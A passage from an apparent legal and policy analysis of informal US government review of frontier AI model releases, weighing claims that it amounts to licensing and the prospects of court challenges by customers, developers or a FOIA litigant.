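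The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the framework voluntary in name only. It argued that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In its view, the government now sets the standards for powerful models, decides who gets them early and determines when companies may release them. In October, an analysis in Lawfare also called the result licensing in practice.

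The think tank mainly objects to secret and unchecked power. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it warns that under secret rules a president could give one political party early access before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It wants Congress to write a law that allows temporary restrictions and requires disclosure and judicial review. It gives no evidence that officials have abused the process in these ways.

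The government is right in the legal sense. Under a licensing law, a company that sells without permission commits an offence, but OpenAI would have broken no known law if it had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Nobody has identified a statute that requires a developer to wait 30 days.

The critics better describe how companies have to behave. Two weeks before OpenAI's launch, Commerce had shut down a competitor's best product on ninety minutes' notice. Lutnick then spoke of having approved Fable 5, and OpenAI waited for a go-ahead. A company deciding whether to refuse a request would have to consider that it might receive a similar letter, even if it thought such a letter unlawful.

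Developers are in one respect worse off than they would be under a licensing law, because a licence usually protects the company that holds it. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had both tested Fable 5 before its launch, but Commerce still restricted it three days after the launch. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, makes this point in criticising the government for turning voluntary review into compulsory oversight.

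### Why a request is harder to challenge than a letter

Legion had a signed order to challenge and could compare its wording with the law. A customer who lost access because of an informal request might not know what officials had asked for or which law, if any, they thought authorized it.

ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review might not apply to such a request, because officials who ask a company to delay a launch are not necessarily exercising any power under that act. This would help a customer only a little, because courts can generally review an agency's action under the APA only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request that a company may lawfully refuse usually has none. The APA also would not cover a request that came directly from the President, because he is not an agency under that statute.

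The customer would also have to show that the government caused the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users whose posts had been removed sued officials who had pressed the companies to police misinformation. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing, partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts and had often acted on them before officials got involved. An AI developer likewise has its own reasons to release a powerful model slowly.

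A customer of OpenAI would have had unusually good evidence that the government's request had an effect, since Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and changed its plan because the government asked. But that would not prove the request was illegal, because officials are allowed to persuade.

Officials are not allowed to coerce people into suppressing speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly told insurers that she would overlook their violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. All nine justices let the NRA's First Amendment claim continue. A customer might compare that offer with Kessler's remark about the tools at BIS's disposal. The comparison is weak unless the customer can show that officials wanted to suppress speech, and the evidence about GPT-5.6 suggests they were concerned about cyberattacks.

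The developer would have a stronger case than its customers, but it has little reason to sue. OpenAI launched after a twelve-day wait. A lawsuit would have taken longer and might have antagonised the officials who would review its next model. Even Anthropic chose to negotiate, though the export order against it was formal and had shut down its best products.

Mootness would be a problem again, though a customer might overcome it more easily than Legion could have. A 30-day review is short by design, and each new model could bring another. The exception for recurring disputes that end before a court can decide them fits such reviews better than it fits an order with no end date. The customer would still need a legal claim against a request that its supplier had accepted.

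Protect Democracy's lawsuit avoids most of these difficulties. FOIA gives anyone who asks for a record the right to sue if an agency wrongly withholds it, so the group does not have to prove that it lost access to a model or that officials coerced anyone. A win could show what officials ask companies to do and what legal authority they think they have, but it would not stop the government from asking companies to delay their releases.
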